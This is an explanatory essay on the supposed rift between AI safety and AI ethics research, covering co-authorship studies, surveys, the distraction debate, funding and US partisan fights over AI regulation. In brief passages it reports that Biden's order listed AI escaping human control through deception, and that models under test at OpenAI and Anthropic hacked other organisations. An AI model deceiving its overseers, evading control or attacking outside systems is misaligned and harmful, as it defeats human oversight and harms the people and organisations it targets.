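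Roytburg and Miller then labelled each paper by its keywords. They counted 2,874 papers with only safety keywords, 2,959 with only ethics keywords and 609 with both. They gave authors the same labels by adding up the keywords in all their papers. To study collaboration, they kept the 4,564 authors who had at least two papers in the collection and linked any two who had written a paper together.

Their main measure was homophily, the share of links that join two people of the same kind. In an example with six researchers, Ana, Ben and Carla work on safety, and each pair has written a paper together. Dev, Elsa and Femi work on ethics, and each pair of them has also written a paper together. Carla and Dev have written one together too. Six of these seven co-authorship links join people in the same field, so homophily is 6/7, or 86%.

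Of the four links that involve a safety researcher, three (75%) are between two safety researchers. The figure for ethics is also 75%. The overall figure is higher than either because the link between Carla and Dev counts only once in the total but counts against each field.

In the real network, overall homophily was 83.1%, with 73.5% for safety and 68.2% for ethics. These figures fit exactly if, in every 1,000 links, 469 join two safety researchers, 362 join two ethics researchers and 169 cross between the fields. The overall figure would then be higher than either field's because all 169 crossing links count against each field, which has fewer links in total. If the same people had chosen their partners at random, about 51% of links would have stayed within a field.

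### Half the authors had worked on both subjects

The figures fit a network with two kinds of author, safety and ethics researchers, but Roytburg and Miller's network had three. Of the 4,564 authors, 1,233 had only safety keywords in their papers, 1,003 had only ethics keywords, and 2,328, or 51%, had both. Roytburg and Miller don't explain how they treated the mixed group when they calculated homophily. They describe the 83.1% as links between authors "exclusively focused on either safety or ethics".

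That can't be right by their own definitions. The paper by Carla and Dev must contain at least one keyword from one of the lists. If it contains a safety keyword, Dev is no longer purely an ethics author, and if it contains an ethics keyword, Carla is no longer purely a safety author. So a pure safety author and a pure ethics author can never have written a paper together. If Roytburg and Miller had left out the mixed authors, homophily would have been 100%. They must have put each mixed author into one camp or the other, presumably according to which keywords were more common in that author's papers. The best-known evidence that researchers stay in their own camp therefore comes from a network in which about half the researchers had published on both subjects.

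The labels also exaggerate homophily in another way. Roytburg and Miller labelled people by their papers, so every joint paper makes its co-authors look more alike. Two people who have only published together will get the same label whatever they think of each other's field. Roytburg and Miller checked their result by shuffling the labels at random, and homophily fell. But shuffling also removes the resemblance created by joint papers, so the check can't show how much of the 83.1% comes from that resemblance. It would be fairer to label each author using only the papers that the co-author didn't help to write.

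The keywords are fairly imprecise. "Explainability" is on the safety list, although explaining why software refused someone a loan is a standard problem in AI ethics. "Hate speech" and "copyright" are on the ethics list, so an engineer who builds a filter for abusive posts may count as an ethics researcher despite having no connection to that community. Errors like these could make the divide look wider or narrower than it is.

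Roytburg and Miller's other well-known result is that 5% of papers make more than 85% of the connections between the fields, so losing a few people would cut the fields off from each other. In their detailed results, which are about authors rather than papers, the best-connected 5% of authors lie on 88.1% of the shortest routes between safety and ethics researchers. When Roytburg and Miller shuffled the safety and ethics labels, the figure was still 86.4%. The result shows very little about safety and ethics in particular, because in almost any network of co-authors, a few people with many collaborators lie on most of the routes.

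They also counted how many pairs of authors were connected by a chain of five or fewer co-author links. The share was 23.6% for pairs of safety researchers, 16.9% for pairs with one researcher from each field, and 15.0% for pairs of ethics researchers. By this measure, ethics researchers were slightly closer to safety researchers than to one another. This looks more like one fairly close community and a scattered collection of people who work on fairness, privacy, law and labour than like two camps.

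Researchers mostly write papers with others who study the same things, and 83.1% is well above 51% even if the labels inflate it. But this doesn't by itself show that the two groups are hostile to each other, since cardiologists and psychiatrists also seldom write papers together and aren't considered rivals.

### Silence was more common than hostility

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh studied what AI ethics and AI safety researchers wrote about each other's field. They collected 1,775 papers from the two main ethics conferences and 1,780 safety papers, many of them from the websites of laboratories and individual researchers. They used a language model to score how seriously each paper discussed the other field and how far it combined the two fields' ideas.

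By this measure, 95.4% of the papers had little or nothing to say about the other field. In the remaining 163, the authors mentioned both fields' concerns without really discussing their differences in 72, tried to connect the two in 59, and attacked or dismissed the other field in 32. Of the 32 hostile papers, 26 came from AI ethics and 6 from AI safety, which supports Häggström's impression that hostility came mainly from the ethics side. But those 26 are only about 1.5% of the ethics papers, so the typical ethics researcher wasn't attacking AI safety.

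The fields also had more in common than researchers seemed to notice. Researchers in both worried that nobody could explain how AI systems reach their answers, that benchmarks were unreliable and that governments lacked suitable rules. They engaged with each other most directly on how to give a machine human values, and whose values those should be. About 30% of the papers that tried to connect the fields dealt with moral reasoning, as did about 31% of the hostile ones, compared with 10% of the papers that ignored the other field. Researchers rarely engaged with the other field on engineering. None of the connecting or hostile papers was about making systems robust against attack, the subject of a fifth of the rest.

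Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that they assumed there were two fields, since they sorted the papers into two groups before they began counting. Their count can show how the groups relate, but not whether there should have been more than two. They also counted only formal papers, while much of the quarrel took place on social media.

Their check on the language model was also weaker than it looks. They scored 272 papers themselves and at first agreed with the model only moderately, at 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for combining ideas, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. Agreement rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after they read the model's reasons and changed some of their own scores.

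### What researchers said in 2026

Bo and colleagues surveyed 93 researchers and interviewed 17. They mainly wanted to learn why so few researchers test AI's effects on real people, but they also asked about collaboration and particular dangers.

The participants rated how likely, how severe and how close four dangers were, including human extinction, biased decisions and the loss of human skills. They rated extinction and biased decisions as more serious than the other two. Technical researchers, governance specialists and people who study technology in its social setting gave similar answers about seriousness, but the governance specialists thought the dangers were closer. At least in this group, people could worry about both extinction and bias.

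The divisions they described were more about methods and status. Technical researchers worked with people from other disciplines less often than anyone else, and they saw less advantage in studies with human participants. Money was part of the reason. One researcher put the cost of a typical computational paper at less than $1,000, while another had abandoned a study of human-AI interaction that would have cost about $300,000. A theoretical researcher avoided human studies because she feared colleagues would see them as women's work and take her less seriously.

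One person who worked on ethical questions said of the two communities that "the methods are different, but the mental structure is the same". But another participant felt that even a conference meant for both leaned towards safety, because "the safety groups have money and presence".

Bo and colleagues recruited mostly through the conference run by the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI. People who refuse to attend events with the other side wouldn't have been there, so the survey probably makes the field look friendlier than it is. The study also found that 77 of the 93 respondents worked in more than one research area. This doesn't rule out two camps, because the areas were technical, sociotechnical, governance and normative research, and someone can do both technical and governance work entirely within AI safety.

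### Texts that people from both sides supported

Joint statements are a more direct test because signing is voluntary. In June 2023, a few weeks after the one-sentence statement on extinction, more than 150 people signed a statement from the FAccT conference, according to VentureBeat. They asked governments to act on years of research into harmful AI, such as algorithms that wrongly deny people healthcare. Gebru signed, and so did researchers at Google DeepMind and Microsoft. The statement came mainly from the ethics community, so it shows only that people inside the large companies supported that community's aims.

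Alondra Nelson, who had led the White House's science office under Biden, also signed. When she shared the statement, she added the view of the AI Policy and Governance Working Group, to which she also belonged. Its members came from different disciplines and held different opinions, but they agreed that neglected present harms and "uncertain hazards and risks on the horizon" both deserved urgent attention.

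Bristow and colleagues point to other broad collaborations. People wrote open letters asking for the European Union's AI Act to cover general-purpose AI, for restrictions on nonconsensual sexual deepfakes, and for protection for outsiders who test companies' models. Each letter made a specific request, as Stix and Maas had recommended, and people could support it without having an opinion about superintelligence.

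The largest joint text is the International AI Safety Report of January 2025, which reviews the evidence on AI's risks. Its authors include Bengio, Hinton and Stuart Russell, who have all warned of catastrophe, as well as Nelson, Narayanan and Kapoor. Roytburg and Miller cite it as an example of the damage the schism has done, because they think it says too little about bias and fairness. They may be right about the omission, but people from both supposed camps wrote the report.

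## Whether warnings of catastrophe crowded out concern for present harms

The distraction argument is partly a prediction, but in 2023 critics and defenders of the warnings mostly asserted or denied it without checking.

They were also talking about different things, because the argument combines separate claims about what the public worries about, what journalists cover, what donors fund and what legislators spend time on. Any of these could be true while the others are false, and each needs evidence that talk of extinction was the cause. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) asks whether the effects that critics blame on extinction talk happened, whether the talk caused them and whether they took anything away from present harms. Most of the available evidence addresses only the first question.

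### What headlines did to public concern

The best evidence is about the public. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reported three survey experiments with 10,800 people. Hoes and Gilardi registered their hypotheses in advance, so they couldn't pick their tests after seeing the results. Study 1, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. Study 2, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and Study 3, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

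Each study had four groups. One group read five headlines, with short opening texts, about AI as a threat to humanity. A second read five about its present harms, a third read five about its benefits, and a control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ in content but not in tone.

Participants then rated possible outcomes of AI for "capability", meaning how likely AI was to cause the outcome or be capable of causing it. In Study 2, Hoes and Gilardi added questions about "likelihood", the chance of the outcome within ten years, and "impact", how significant it would be if it happened. They did so because they realised that the capability question might be mixing likelihood and impact.

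The table shows the effect of reading the headlines about catastrophe. The figures in brackets are p-values, adjusted for the number of hypotheses tested. A p-value measures how likely chance alone would be to produce such a result.

| What participants rated | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause catastrophe (1 to 5) | +0.28 (<0.01) | – | +0.25 (0.01) |
| AI's capability to cause present harms (1 to 5) | +0.18 (<0.01) | – | +0.12 (0.22) |
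| Likelihood of present harms (1 to 10) | – | +0.36 (0.37) | +0.07 (0.71) |
| Impact of present harms (1 to 10) | – | −0.42 (0.051) | +0.11 (0.67) |

The headlines made people more inclined to believe that AI could cause a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The evidence was weaker in Study 3, which used a ten-point scale for the same question. The headlines did not consistently lower concern about present harms, and in Study 1 they raised it.

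The fall of 0.42 in Study 2 is the awkward result because it fits the distraction argument. Its adjusted P-value is only just above the usual threshold of 0.05, which is not enough reason to dismiss it. But Hoes and Gilardi had registered 27 hypotheses for that study, and one or two would probably pass an unadjusted test by chance even if the headlines had no effect. Study 3 is a better reason for doubt, because it found a small rise, with a margin of error of roughly 0.3 points either way, and so should have detected a fall as large as 0.42. However, it wasn't an exact repeat, since its participants rated every statement rather than one of each kind, and none of them were British.

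People also thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than catastrophe, and more likely to, whichever headlines they had read. They rated the impact of the two about equally. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post by a writer who takes extinction seriously, points out that the likelihood ratings show only that people think catastrophe is less likely, not that they care about it less. The post also praises Arvind Narayanan, who in 2023 had questioned the urgency of extinction warnings, for publicly changing his mind.

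The experiments test a rather mild form of distraction. Someone can rate both dangers nine out of ten and still write to their senator about only one. The control group read nothing, so the experiments didn't test whether stories about extinction take the place of stories about bias, as they might for a newspaper reader. Five headlines are also a poor substitute for years of coverage. Nor can the experiments show how a foundation will divide its budget, which field a doctoral student will enter or which bill a committee will take up. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise treats the result as evidence against distraction in individuals but leaves the question open for institutions, where Domínguez Hernández and colleagues have argued that influential policy agendas can hide documented harms.

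A much smaller experiment tested whether the order of questions affected people's answers. Its author, who was taking a course on AI safety, surveyed 82 people, asking some about AI safety first and others about AI bias first. Those who began with safety did not consider bias less important and were no less willing to support policies or research funding to address it. They were somewhat more supportive of policies against bias. But a survey this small can miss all but large effects, and because it made several comparisons, the greater support for those policies may be due to chance.

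Warnings of extinction may also be too unpersuasive to crowd out much concern for present harms. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) describes a test of campaign messages on 1,063 people, in which existential risk was the least effective theme in every demographic group. Messages about jobs and children worked best.

### Whether the news had room for both

News coverage of AI was growing so fast that a topic could get a smaller share of the coverage and still appear in more articles. In the sample used in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024), the monthly average rose from 132 articles before ChatGPT's release to 842 afterwards. If the share about present harms had halved, there would still have been about three times as many articles on them each month. But readers' time and front-page space did not grow sixfold.

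Existential risk was also a minor theme in news coverage. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) analysed 16,312 English-language articles about AI's negative effects, published in 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024. About 7% mentioned existential risks, a category that included loss of control, while 13% covered discrimination and bias, nearly 14% covered privacy, and about a quarter covered economic harms such as lost jobs. One article could count in several categories. A critic could fairly object that a speculative danger still received more than half as much coverage as documented discrimination.

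These figures are approximate. Allaham and colleagues could retrieve only about a quarter of the articles they wanted, mostly because of paywalls and dead links, and the language model that sorted the harms put about 15% of a checked sample in clearly wrong categories. Their regional comparisons give mixed evidence on the distraction argument. European outlets gave more space than average both to existential risks and to rights and social harms, which suggests that coverage of these subjects rose together. African outlets gave the least space to existential risks and the most to social harms, which fits the distraction argument.

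*Setting the AI Agenda* (2024), a study of Swedish opinion articles, found more emphasis on short-term risks after ChatGPT's release, while long-term risks hardly featured. Sweden may be unusual, but its newspapers carried the same international news about the pause letter.

Late in 2023 a researcher in AI governance, who admitted to being closer to the safety side, posted other indirect evidence on the effective altruism movement's forum. Google searches for prominent AI ethics researchers and organisations were mostly at least as frequent after that spring's warnings as before, while interest in extinction soon fell back. The researcher then estimated how searches about extinction affected searches for 14 other topics, after allowing for general interest in AI. Most effects were too small to distinguish from zero. Interest in Emily Bender and the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns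 against biased AI, appeared to rise, and interest in copyright appeared to fall. Searches for "AI ethics" also appeared to fall slightly, which the researcher left out of the summary. The method assumes that only general interest in AI drove both kinds of search, which the researcher conceded was untrue.

The same post showed that Bender, Narayanan and Meredith Whittaker gained Twitter followers faster around the time of the warnings. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because all three were publicly criticising the warnings and new followers may have been drawn by the dispute. Bender's new followers weren't necessarily more interested in news of wrongful arrests.

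The researcher also considered a popular comparison with environmentalism, where people seldom complain that climate change distracts from older problems. Perhaps they should, since air pollution contributes to about a tenth of deaths worldwide. But rich countries had largely controlled their air pollution before they took up climate change, and poorer countries remained concerned about theirs. The researcher concluded that the comparison couldn't settle whether warnings of catastrophe distract from AI's present harms.

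### Who got the money

Critics are right that catastrophic risk attracts more philanthropic money. *AI safety funder bulletin* estimates that Coefficient Giving alone gave $400 million to AI safety in 2025 and would give about $1 billion in 2026. Its estimates for all listed funders total roughly $550 million for 2025 and $1.8 billion for 2026, though many are guesses and some money is counted twice. The programme that the MacArthur Foundation and nine others announced in 2025 averages $100 million a year, not all of it for work on present harms. Its first pooled grants, announced in May 2026, came to just over $18 million, including $500,000 each for DAIR and the AI Now Institute, according to the Mellon Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* (2026). Other funders also support work on present harms, but closing the gap would take a great deal of money not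 counted here.

AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) says that longtermism and effective altruism "receive outsized resources", and these figures make the complaint understandable. But a funding gap doesn't prove that AI safety took money from work on present harms. AI safety is one of about a dozen causes that Coefficient Giving supports. If its donors stopped fearing an AI catastrophe, they would probably spend more on the other causes before turning to biased hiring software.

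Grants to AI ethics groups also continued after the warnings. The forum researcher found that the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League a five-year grant of $570,000 in 2021 and a three-year grant of $1.33 million in August 2023. Ford's support for DAIR rose from $1 million over three years to $1.1 million over two. Both were established organisations with loyal funders, so their grants provide little evidence about how newcomers fared.

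Concern about catastrophe more plausibly displaced work on present harms in research budgets that could have funded either. Bo and colleagues observe that past grant programmes, including those of OpenAI and Britain's AI Security Institute, have mainly supported technical safety research, especially on alignment, rather than more expensive studies with human participants. The institute is a government body, and the money it spent on alignment could have gone to research on how AI affects its users. A student who could work on either wrongful arrests or deceptive models also has a reason to choose the field with more grants, so AI ethics can lose researchers even if its own funding is not cut.

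### What legislators spent their time on

Governments began discussing present harms before catastrophic ones. Campos and Schiff write that AI ethics has had "unusual success" for a young field in gaining policymakers' attention, and that most government AI strategy documents discuss ethics at length.

*Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) counted the risks in 684 American federal documents on AI from January 2020 to January 2026. The documents include laws, orders and many proposals that never passed.

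| Risk | Documents that mention it | Documents that treat it in detail |
|---|---|---|
| Competition that rewards haste | 251 | 41 |
| Loss of privacy | 184 | 48 |
| Dangerous capabilities, such as weapons development | 123 | 40 |
| Discrimination | 87 | 37 |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 38 | 10 |
| Environmental harm | 38 | 2 |
| Inequality and worse jobs | 36 | 7 |

The fear at the centre of the 2023 warnings, that AI would pursue goals of its own, appears in less than half as many documents as discrimination does. Dangerous capabilities appear in more, so the documents did cover catastrophic risk. Hung and colleagues used an AI model to sort the documents, and MIT's *Risk subdomain* cautions that such models tend to mark a risk as covered when a document contains only general language about governance. The count also gives a failed bill the same weight as a presidential order. Most importantly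 here, it combines six years, so it can't show whether attention to discrimination fell after 2023.

Evidence from the months after the warnings is mixed. Biden's executive order addressed present harms, and Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League, called it comprehensive. Members of Congress from both parties introduced bills on deepfakes, workers' rights and election interference. The Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, analyzed 28 congressional hearings in *Tech group uses AI to analyze AI hearing testimony from lawmakers* (2023) and found that by the end of the year Congress had moved from discussing a new AI agency towards discussing specific harms and remedies. The group had an interest in that conclusion, since many technology companies would rather not have a new agency.

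The Bletchley summit fits the distraction argument better. Three of its four round tables on risk dealt with subjects related to catastrophe, and the fourth covered democracy, rights and fairness together. The organisers had explained that national laws and existing international talks were better places to deal with present harms. That division is reasonable if heads of government give the other talks as much attention, but they seldom do.

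If something did crowd out present harms in Congress, competition with China is more likely to have done so than warnings of extinction. *What Washington Says About AGI*, written by someone sympathetic to AI safety, used AI models to search for and score every member's public statements. It found no substantial statement on AI from 151 members, and only about 20 who took AGI seriously, but most of those who discussed AI brought up China. The scores are noisy, though the contrast is large. Other countries' legislators have also been more interested in promoting AI than in restraining it. *Meeting the Coming Wave* (Chueri and Törnberg, 2026) examined 1.5 million speeches in 33 parliaments and found that talk of AI and work had increased since 2023 but still made up less than 1% of speeches in 2026. When speakers proposed a response, 55% of the mentions were of investment and adoption and 22%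 were of regulation or restriction.

Congress became more interested in loss of control during 2026. At a House round table in April, members raised sexual deepfakes and leaks of government data alongside fears of destruction, according to *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (Office of Rep. Min, 2026). In August a letter from the Office of Rep. Casar (2026) called for open hearings with the heads of the largest AI companies, because OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that models under test had hacked other organisations. By September members of both parties were proposing rules in response to such incidents, according to *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026). The hacks were hard to assign to either side of the old argument, because they were present harms that came from a failure to control AI.

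## How AI regulation moved from bipartisan ground to party conflict

In 2019 Idaho's heavily Republican legislature voted unanimously to regulate software that helps judges decide whom to release before trial. Five years later the national Republican Party promised to repeal President Biden's executive order on AI, which it said imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas". In surveys from 2021 to 2023, Republican officials expected much the same dangers from AI as Democratic officials did, but they were less willing to have government deal with them.

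Federal policy also began with some overlap between the parties. In 2019 Trump became the first president to sign an executive order on AI. In it, he told agencies to prioritize AI research and to protect civil liberties, privacy and "American values". Near the end of his first term he signed another, on trustworthy AI in government. Both policies carried over into Biden's administration, according to an Associated Press report in Fortune.

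### Four triggers in the state legislatures

States considered about 150 bills on AI and algorithms between 2019 and 2022. They enacted 19 measures specifically about AI, most of which only encouraged its use or set up bodies to study it. *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026) uses four of the few measures that imposed rules to examine when legislators began to vote by party.

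They identified four possible triggers of party conflict. Legislators may divide over how to define the problem, since the parties have long argued about racial bias, while secret software is a new complaint. They may divide over the policy tool, such as whether a company must notify people or report to a regulator. Legislators also respond to the stakeholders who testify, such as insurers or civil rights groups. And they may treat a bill as part of a policy area, such as policing, where the parties have settled positions.

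The Idaho bill nearly failed because people disagreed about what the problem was. It concerned pretrial risk assessment software, which estimates the risk of releasing a defendant before trial. The original bill required proof that such software was free from bias, and supporters told a House committee that the software could bring racial bias into the courts. One representative answered that no such bias existed. A lawyer speaking for the state's criminal defence attorneys objected that biased algorithms were only a theoretical injustice, while the existing bail system, which favours people with money, was a real one.

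The bill's Republican sponsor, Greg Chaney, then changed his argument. He said the main problem was that nobody could tell how much weight the software gave each factor, and that "at a minimum we need to see inside the black box". After the committee narrowly approved the bill, he dropped the requirement to prove that the software was free of bias. The amended bill let the public inspect all documents about the software, with no exception for trade secrets, and no legislator voted against it.

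Business interests also contributed to Idaho's unanimity. Bail companies make money when defendants have to pay to get out of jail, so software that helps judges release people without payment threatens their business. Jeff Clayton, the director of their trade association, helped draft and amend the bill and testified for it. Republicans can have a reason to support regulation when AI might disrupt an existing business.

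In 2019 Illinois passed a law, with support from both parties, that required employers to notify job applicants and get their consent before using AI to analyse their video interviews. In 2021 legislators considered an amendment to add a reporting requirement. Employers who relied on AI alone to choose whom to interview in person would have to report their applicants' race and ethnicity to the state. The amendment had no enforcement provisions, and one Republican defended it as "dipping our toe in the water". It passed, but a small group of Republicans voted against it.

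Colorado's two bills make the best comparison, because the same legislature considered them a year apart. The 2021 bill required insurers to test their pricing systems for discrimination against protected groups and report the results. Ten insurance associations, two chambers of commerce and two insurance agents testified against it or asked for major exemptions. Twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups testified in favour, and no academics testified. The bill passed on a party-line vote.

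The 2022 bill was stricter than the insurance bill. It paused purchases of facial recognition by police and public schools, imposed temporary rules and created a group to write permanent ones. But more Republicans supported it, including some who had loudly opposed the insurance bill. Racial bias was only one of several concerns in the debate. Six academics testified, all in favour, and an association of police chiefs also wanted a pause. Only a security industry representative and someone from Clearview AI, which sells facial recognition, spoke against it. Jacobson and colleagues think covering schools also helped, because legislators didn't see the bill purely as a policing bill. They use the term "subsystem shopping" for when supporters attach a bill to the policy area that offers the best chance of agreement.

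Four cases can't show which trigger mattered most, since the problem, the witnesses and the policy area all changed between Colorado's two bills. Jacobson and colleagues also studied only bills that became law, so they would have missed any that party conflict stopped. But Republicans in Colorado didn't reject every strict rule or every bill that mentioned race, so the cases there count against explaining the conflict by either feature alone.

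### What officials feared and what they wanted done

Jacobson and colleagues also emailed a survey about AI to 7,355 state legislators in December 2021. Only 129 offices, about 2%, replied.

| Answer | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| AI's social and ethical risks are a major concern | 76% | 70% |
| Would support a law on data privacy | 70% | 61% |
| Government should formally regulate AI | 67% | 38% |
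| Risks outweigh benefits in personalised recommendations | 53% | 48% |
| Risks outweigh benefits in self-driving cars | 28% | 31% |
| Risks outweigh benefits in police use of AI | 51% | 18% |
| Risks outweigh benefits in autonomous weapons | 65% | 29% |

The parties largely agreed that AI was risky, and 65% of all respondents wanted to start regulating it immediately. Most Republicans who did not want formal regulation preferred government oversight without binding rules, and only 8% of all Republicans would have let companies regulate themselves. But the parties differed sharply over the police and the military, which they had argued about long before AI.

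The sample contained only about 43 Democrats and 84 Republicans. With so few people, the 6-point gap on social and ethical risks could easily be due to chance, but the 29-point gap on formal regulation probably isn't. The low response rate is a more serious problem, because legislators who already cared about AI may have been more likely to respond. Republicans made up 65% of the sample but only 54% of all state legislators, which affects the overall figures more than the comparison between parties.

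Larger surveys of county, city and township officials found a similar pattern. For *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) surveyed 524 elected officials in spring 2022 and 504 a year later, after ChatGPT's release. Democrats and Republicans had similar expectations about most of AI's effects, but Democrats were more likely to support almost every policy for dealing with them.

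Support for government regulation of AI rose from 75% to 84% among Democrats and from 43% to 68% among Republicans, halving the gap between the parties from 32 points to 16. ChatGPT may not have been the only cause. Local Republicans were moving towards regulation only months before their national leaders began to attack it. Hatz and colleagues thought the narrower gap would probably help efforts in Congress to write a comprehensive AI law with support from both parties, but no such law passed.

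### "Woke AI" and the two meanings of bias

Democrats and researchers in the AI ethics community usually used "bias" to mean that software treated some groups of people worse than others, for example by misidentifying Black suspects. In early 2023 conservatives began using the word to mean that chatbots favoured the political left.

The complaint spread after National Review, a conservative magazine, accused ChatGPT of leaning left. The magazine complained, for example, that the chatbot would not explain why drag queen story hour, an event at which drag performers read to children, is bad. Conservatives began to test ChatGPT themselves and posted the results. *Is ChatGPT 'woke'?* (2023) reports that they found it praised Biden as "a leader with a heart so true" and refused to use a racial slur even to prevent an imaginary nuclear apocalypse. Elon Musk called the matter "a serious concern".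 Fortune (2023) reported that by the end of February he was planning a rival "based" AI. Conservatives use "based" as a slang term in contrast to "woke".

Vice's *Conservatives Are Panicking About AI Bias, Think ChatGPT Has Gone 'Woke'* replied that experts had warned of biased AI for years and that conservatives were ignoring the well-documented bias against minorities. National Review (2023) complained in turn that critics wanted to argue all at once that the political bias didn't exist, didn't matter, and was actually good.

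Both complaints could be true at once. One company might make its chatbot more left-wing by training it to avoid insulting minorities, while another company's software kept misidentifying Black suspects. Someone worried about either problem could reasonably want companies to disclose how they train and test their models. But politicians who promised to fight "bias" now had to say which kind they meant, and their answers usually followed party lines.

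Worry about "woke AI" was separate from worry about catastrophic risk. Musk signed the pause letter within weeks of news that he was planning a "based" AI. He evidently thought AI could be both too left-wing and too dangerous.

### Biden's order of October 2023

Biden's executive order *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023) addressed both safety and discrimination. Its eight principles also covered competition, workers, consumers, privacy, the government's own use of AI and American leadership abroad.

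The safety rules applied to what the order called "dual-use foundation models", large general-purpose models that could seriously threaten security. It gave three examples of the danger: helping non-experts make biological or other weapons of mass destruction, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and escaping human control through deception. With the last example, the president wrote a concern that came from the AI safety community into federal policy.

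Developers of such models had to tell the government about their training plans, how they protected the finished models from theft, and how the models performed when testers looked for dangerous behaviour. Until officials set a more precise threshold, the rule covered any model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> mathematical operations, or 10<sup>23</sup> if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Owners of the largest computing clusters, those capable of 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second, also had to report them. A cluster of that size would need about 12 days at full theoretical speed to reach the general threshold. The rule did not require permission to train or release a model.

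Biden invoked the Defense Production Act to make companies report. The law dates from the Korean War and gives presidents broad powers over private industry for national defence.

Elsewhere in the order, he wrote that AI policy must be consistent with his administration's "dedication to advancing equity and civil rights". He promised to build on his Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a set of non-binding principles, and on an earlier order about racial equity. The definition of adversarial testing also covered both subjects, since testers might look for "harmful or discriminatory outputs".

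This breadth helped the order win praise from people who had been arguing with each other all year, including Joy Buolamwini of the Algorithmic Justice League. It also gave any politician who disliked one part a reason to attack the whole order.

### From emergency powers to "Radical Leftwing ideas"

The first organised objections concerned the Defense Production Act. Two weeks after Biden signed the order, the foundation of Americans for Prosperity, a conservative group that campaigns for smaller government, demanded records on why he had used emergency powers. AI "is a reality, not an emergency", it argued in *AFP Foundation Launches FOIA Investigation of Biden Overreach on AI* (2023). In December Cathy McMorris Rodgers, the Republican chair of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, called Biden's use of the act inconsistent because he had not used it to speed up environmental permits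 for chip factories, according to Axios' *GOP digs in on Biden's use of defense powers for AI* (2023).

Senator Mike Rounds made the same objection in Politico's *Conservatives prepare attack on Biden's AI order* (2024), saying "There's not a national emergency" on AI. Rounds was one of the Republicans working with Chuck Schumer on AI legislation, so he did not oppose all AI rules. Others thought Biden had bypassed Congress. At a U.S. House hearing, one member argued that Congress had "wisely" chosen not to let the administration regulate AI differently from other technologies, but that Biden had done so anyway. The Washington Times (2024) reported that by March 2024 the House Oversight Committee was divided over whether the order was an illegal abuse of power.

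These were objections to the policy tool, so a senator could accept that AI might help someone make a biological weapon and still think only Congress should decide what companies must report.

Trump instead objected to the order on free-speech grounds. At a rally in Iowa in December 2023, he promised to cancel it and "ban the use of AI to censor the speech of American citizens" (The Washington Times, 2024). But the order hardly dealt with online speech. Its closest provisions concerned labels and watermarks for AI-generated content, as Defense One's *Trump pledges to ax Biden's AI-safety order* (2024) pointed out. Trump had connected AI policy to a grievance his supporters already had about social media companies.

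The party's leaders adopted his position on 8 July 2024, and convention delegates approved it a week later. The Republican Party (2024) gave AI two sentences in its platform, between cryptocurrency and space. In the first, it promised to repeal Biden's "dangerous" order, which it said hindered innovation and imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas on the development of this technology". In the second, it supported AI development "rooted in Free Speech and Human Flourishing". The party did not say which ideas were left-wing, and did not mention safety tests or emergency powers. In his 92-minute convention speech, Trump mentioned AI only when talking about how much electricity it would need.

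The Democratic platform did not take the opposite position. According to GZERO Media's *What do Democrats want for AI?*, it mentioned AI three times, as a field for research and jobs, as a military technology, and as one of the areas where rules needed to catch up with innovation. Kamala Harris promised her convention that she would keep America in the lead on space and AI, and that America, not China, would win "the competition for the 21st century". Voters who compared the platforms would have seen that Republicans opposed Biden's order, but would have found no disagreement between the parties about catastrophic risk.

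Polls at the time suggest that many Republican voters did not share their party's hostility to the order's safety provisions. In autumn 2023, Ipsos found that more than 70% of both Democrats and Republicans supported standards and tests to make AI safe and secure. In June 2024, an AI Policy Institute poll reported by TIME found that 75% of both groups preferred a "careful controlled approach" over racing to build extremely powerful AI. The Ipsos result is better evidence, because the institute campaigns for AI safety and its question offered only those two extremes.

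### One meeting of the Senate Commerce Committee

The Senate Commerce Committee considered safety, discrimination and Biden's order at one meeting on 31 July 2024, so the meeting helps show what Republicans objected to.

Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, proposed an amendment to rescind Biden's executive order on AI. The committee rejected it 14 to 12, along party lines, according to Communications Daily's *Senate Republicans Suggest Trump Should Rescind Biden's AI EO* (2024). Maria Cantwell, the Democratic chair, complained that the order wasn't in any of the bills before the committee.

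The same committee approved a bill to give the AI Safety Institute, which tested advanced models, a permanent basis in law. It did so by voice vote, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Executive Session* (2024). Cantwell and the Republican Todd Young had written the amended version, and OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft had endorsed the bill.

Cruz attached an amendment on discrimination to the bill. The amendment directed the president to forbid federal agencies from saying, among other things, that AI systems should be "designed in an equitable way", as Transformer reported. Democrats, who held the majority, indicated they would address it later, according to FedScoop's *Sen. Ted Cruz takes aim at AI Executive Order*. Before the meeting, Cruz had proposed a ten-year moratorium on rules from Biden's order or the AI Bill of Rights. That proposal would have barred agencies from anything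 related to the idea that the United States is "fundamentally racist or sexist", according to Axios' *Senate Commerce leaders splinter on AI* (2024).

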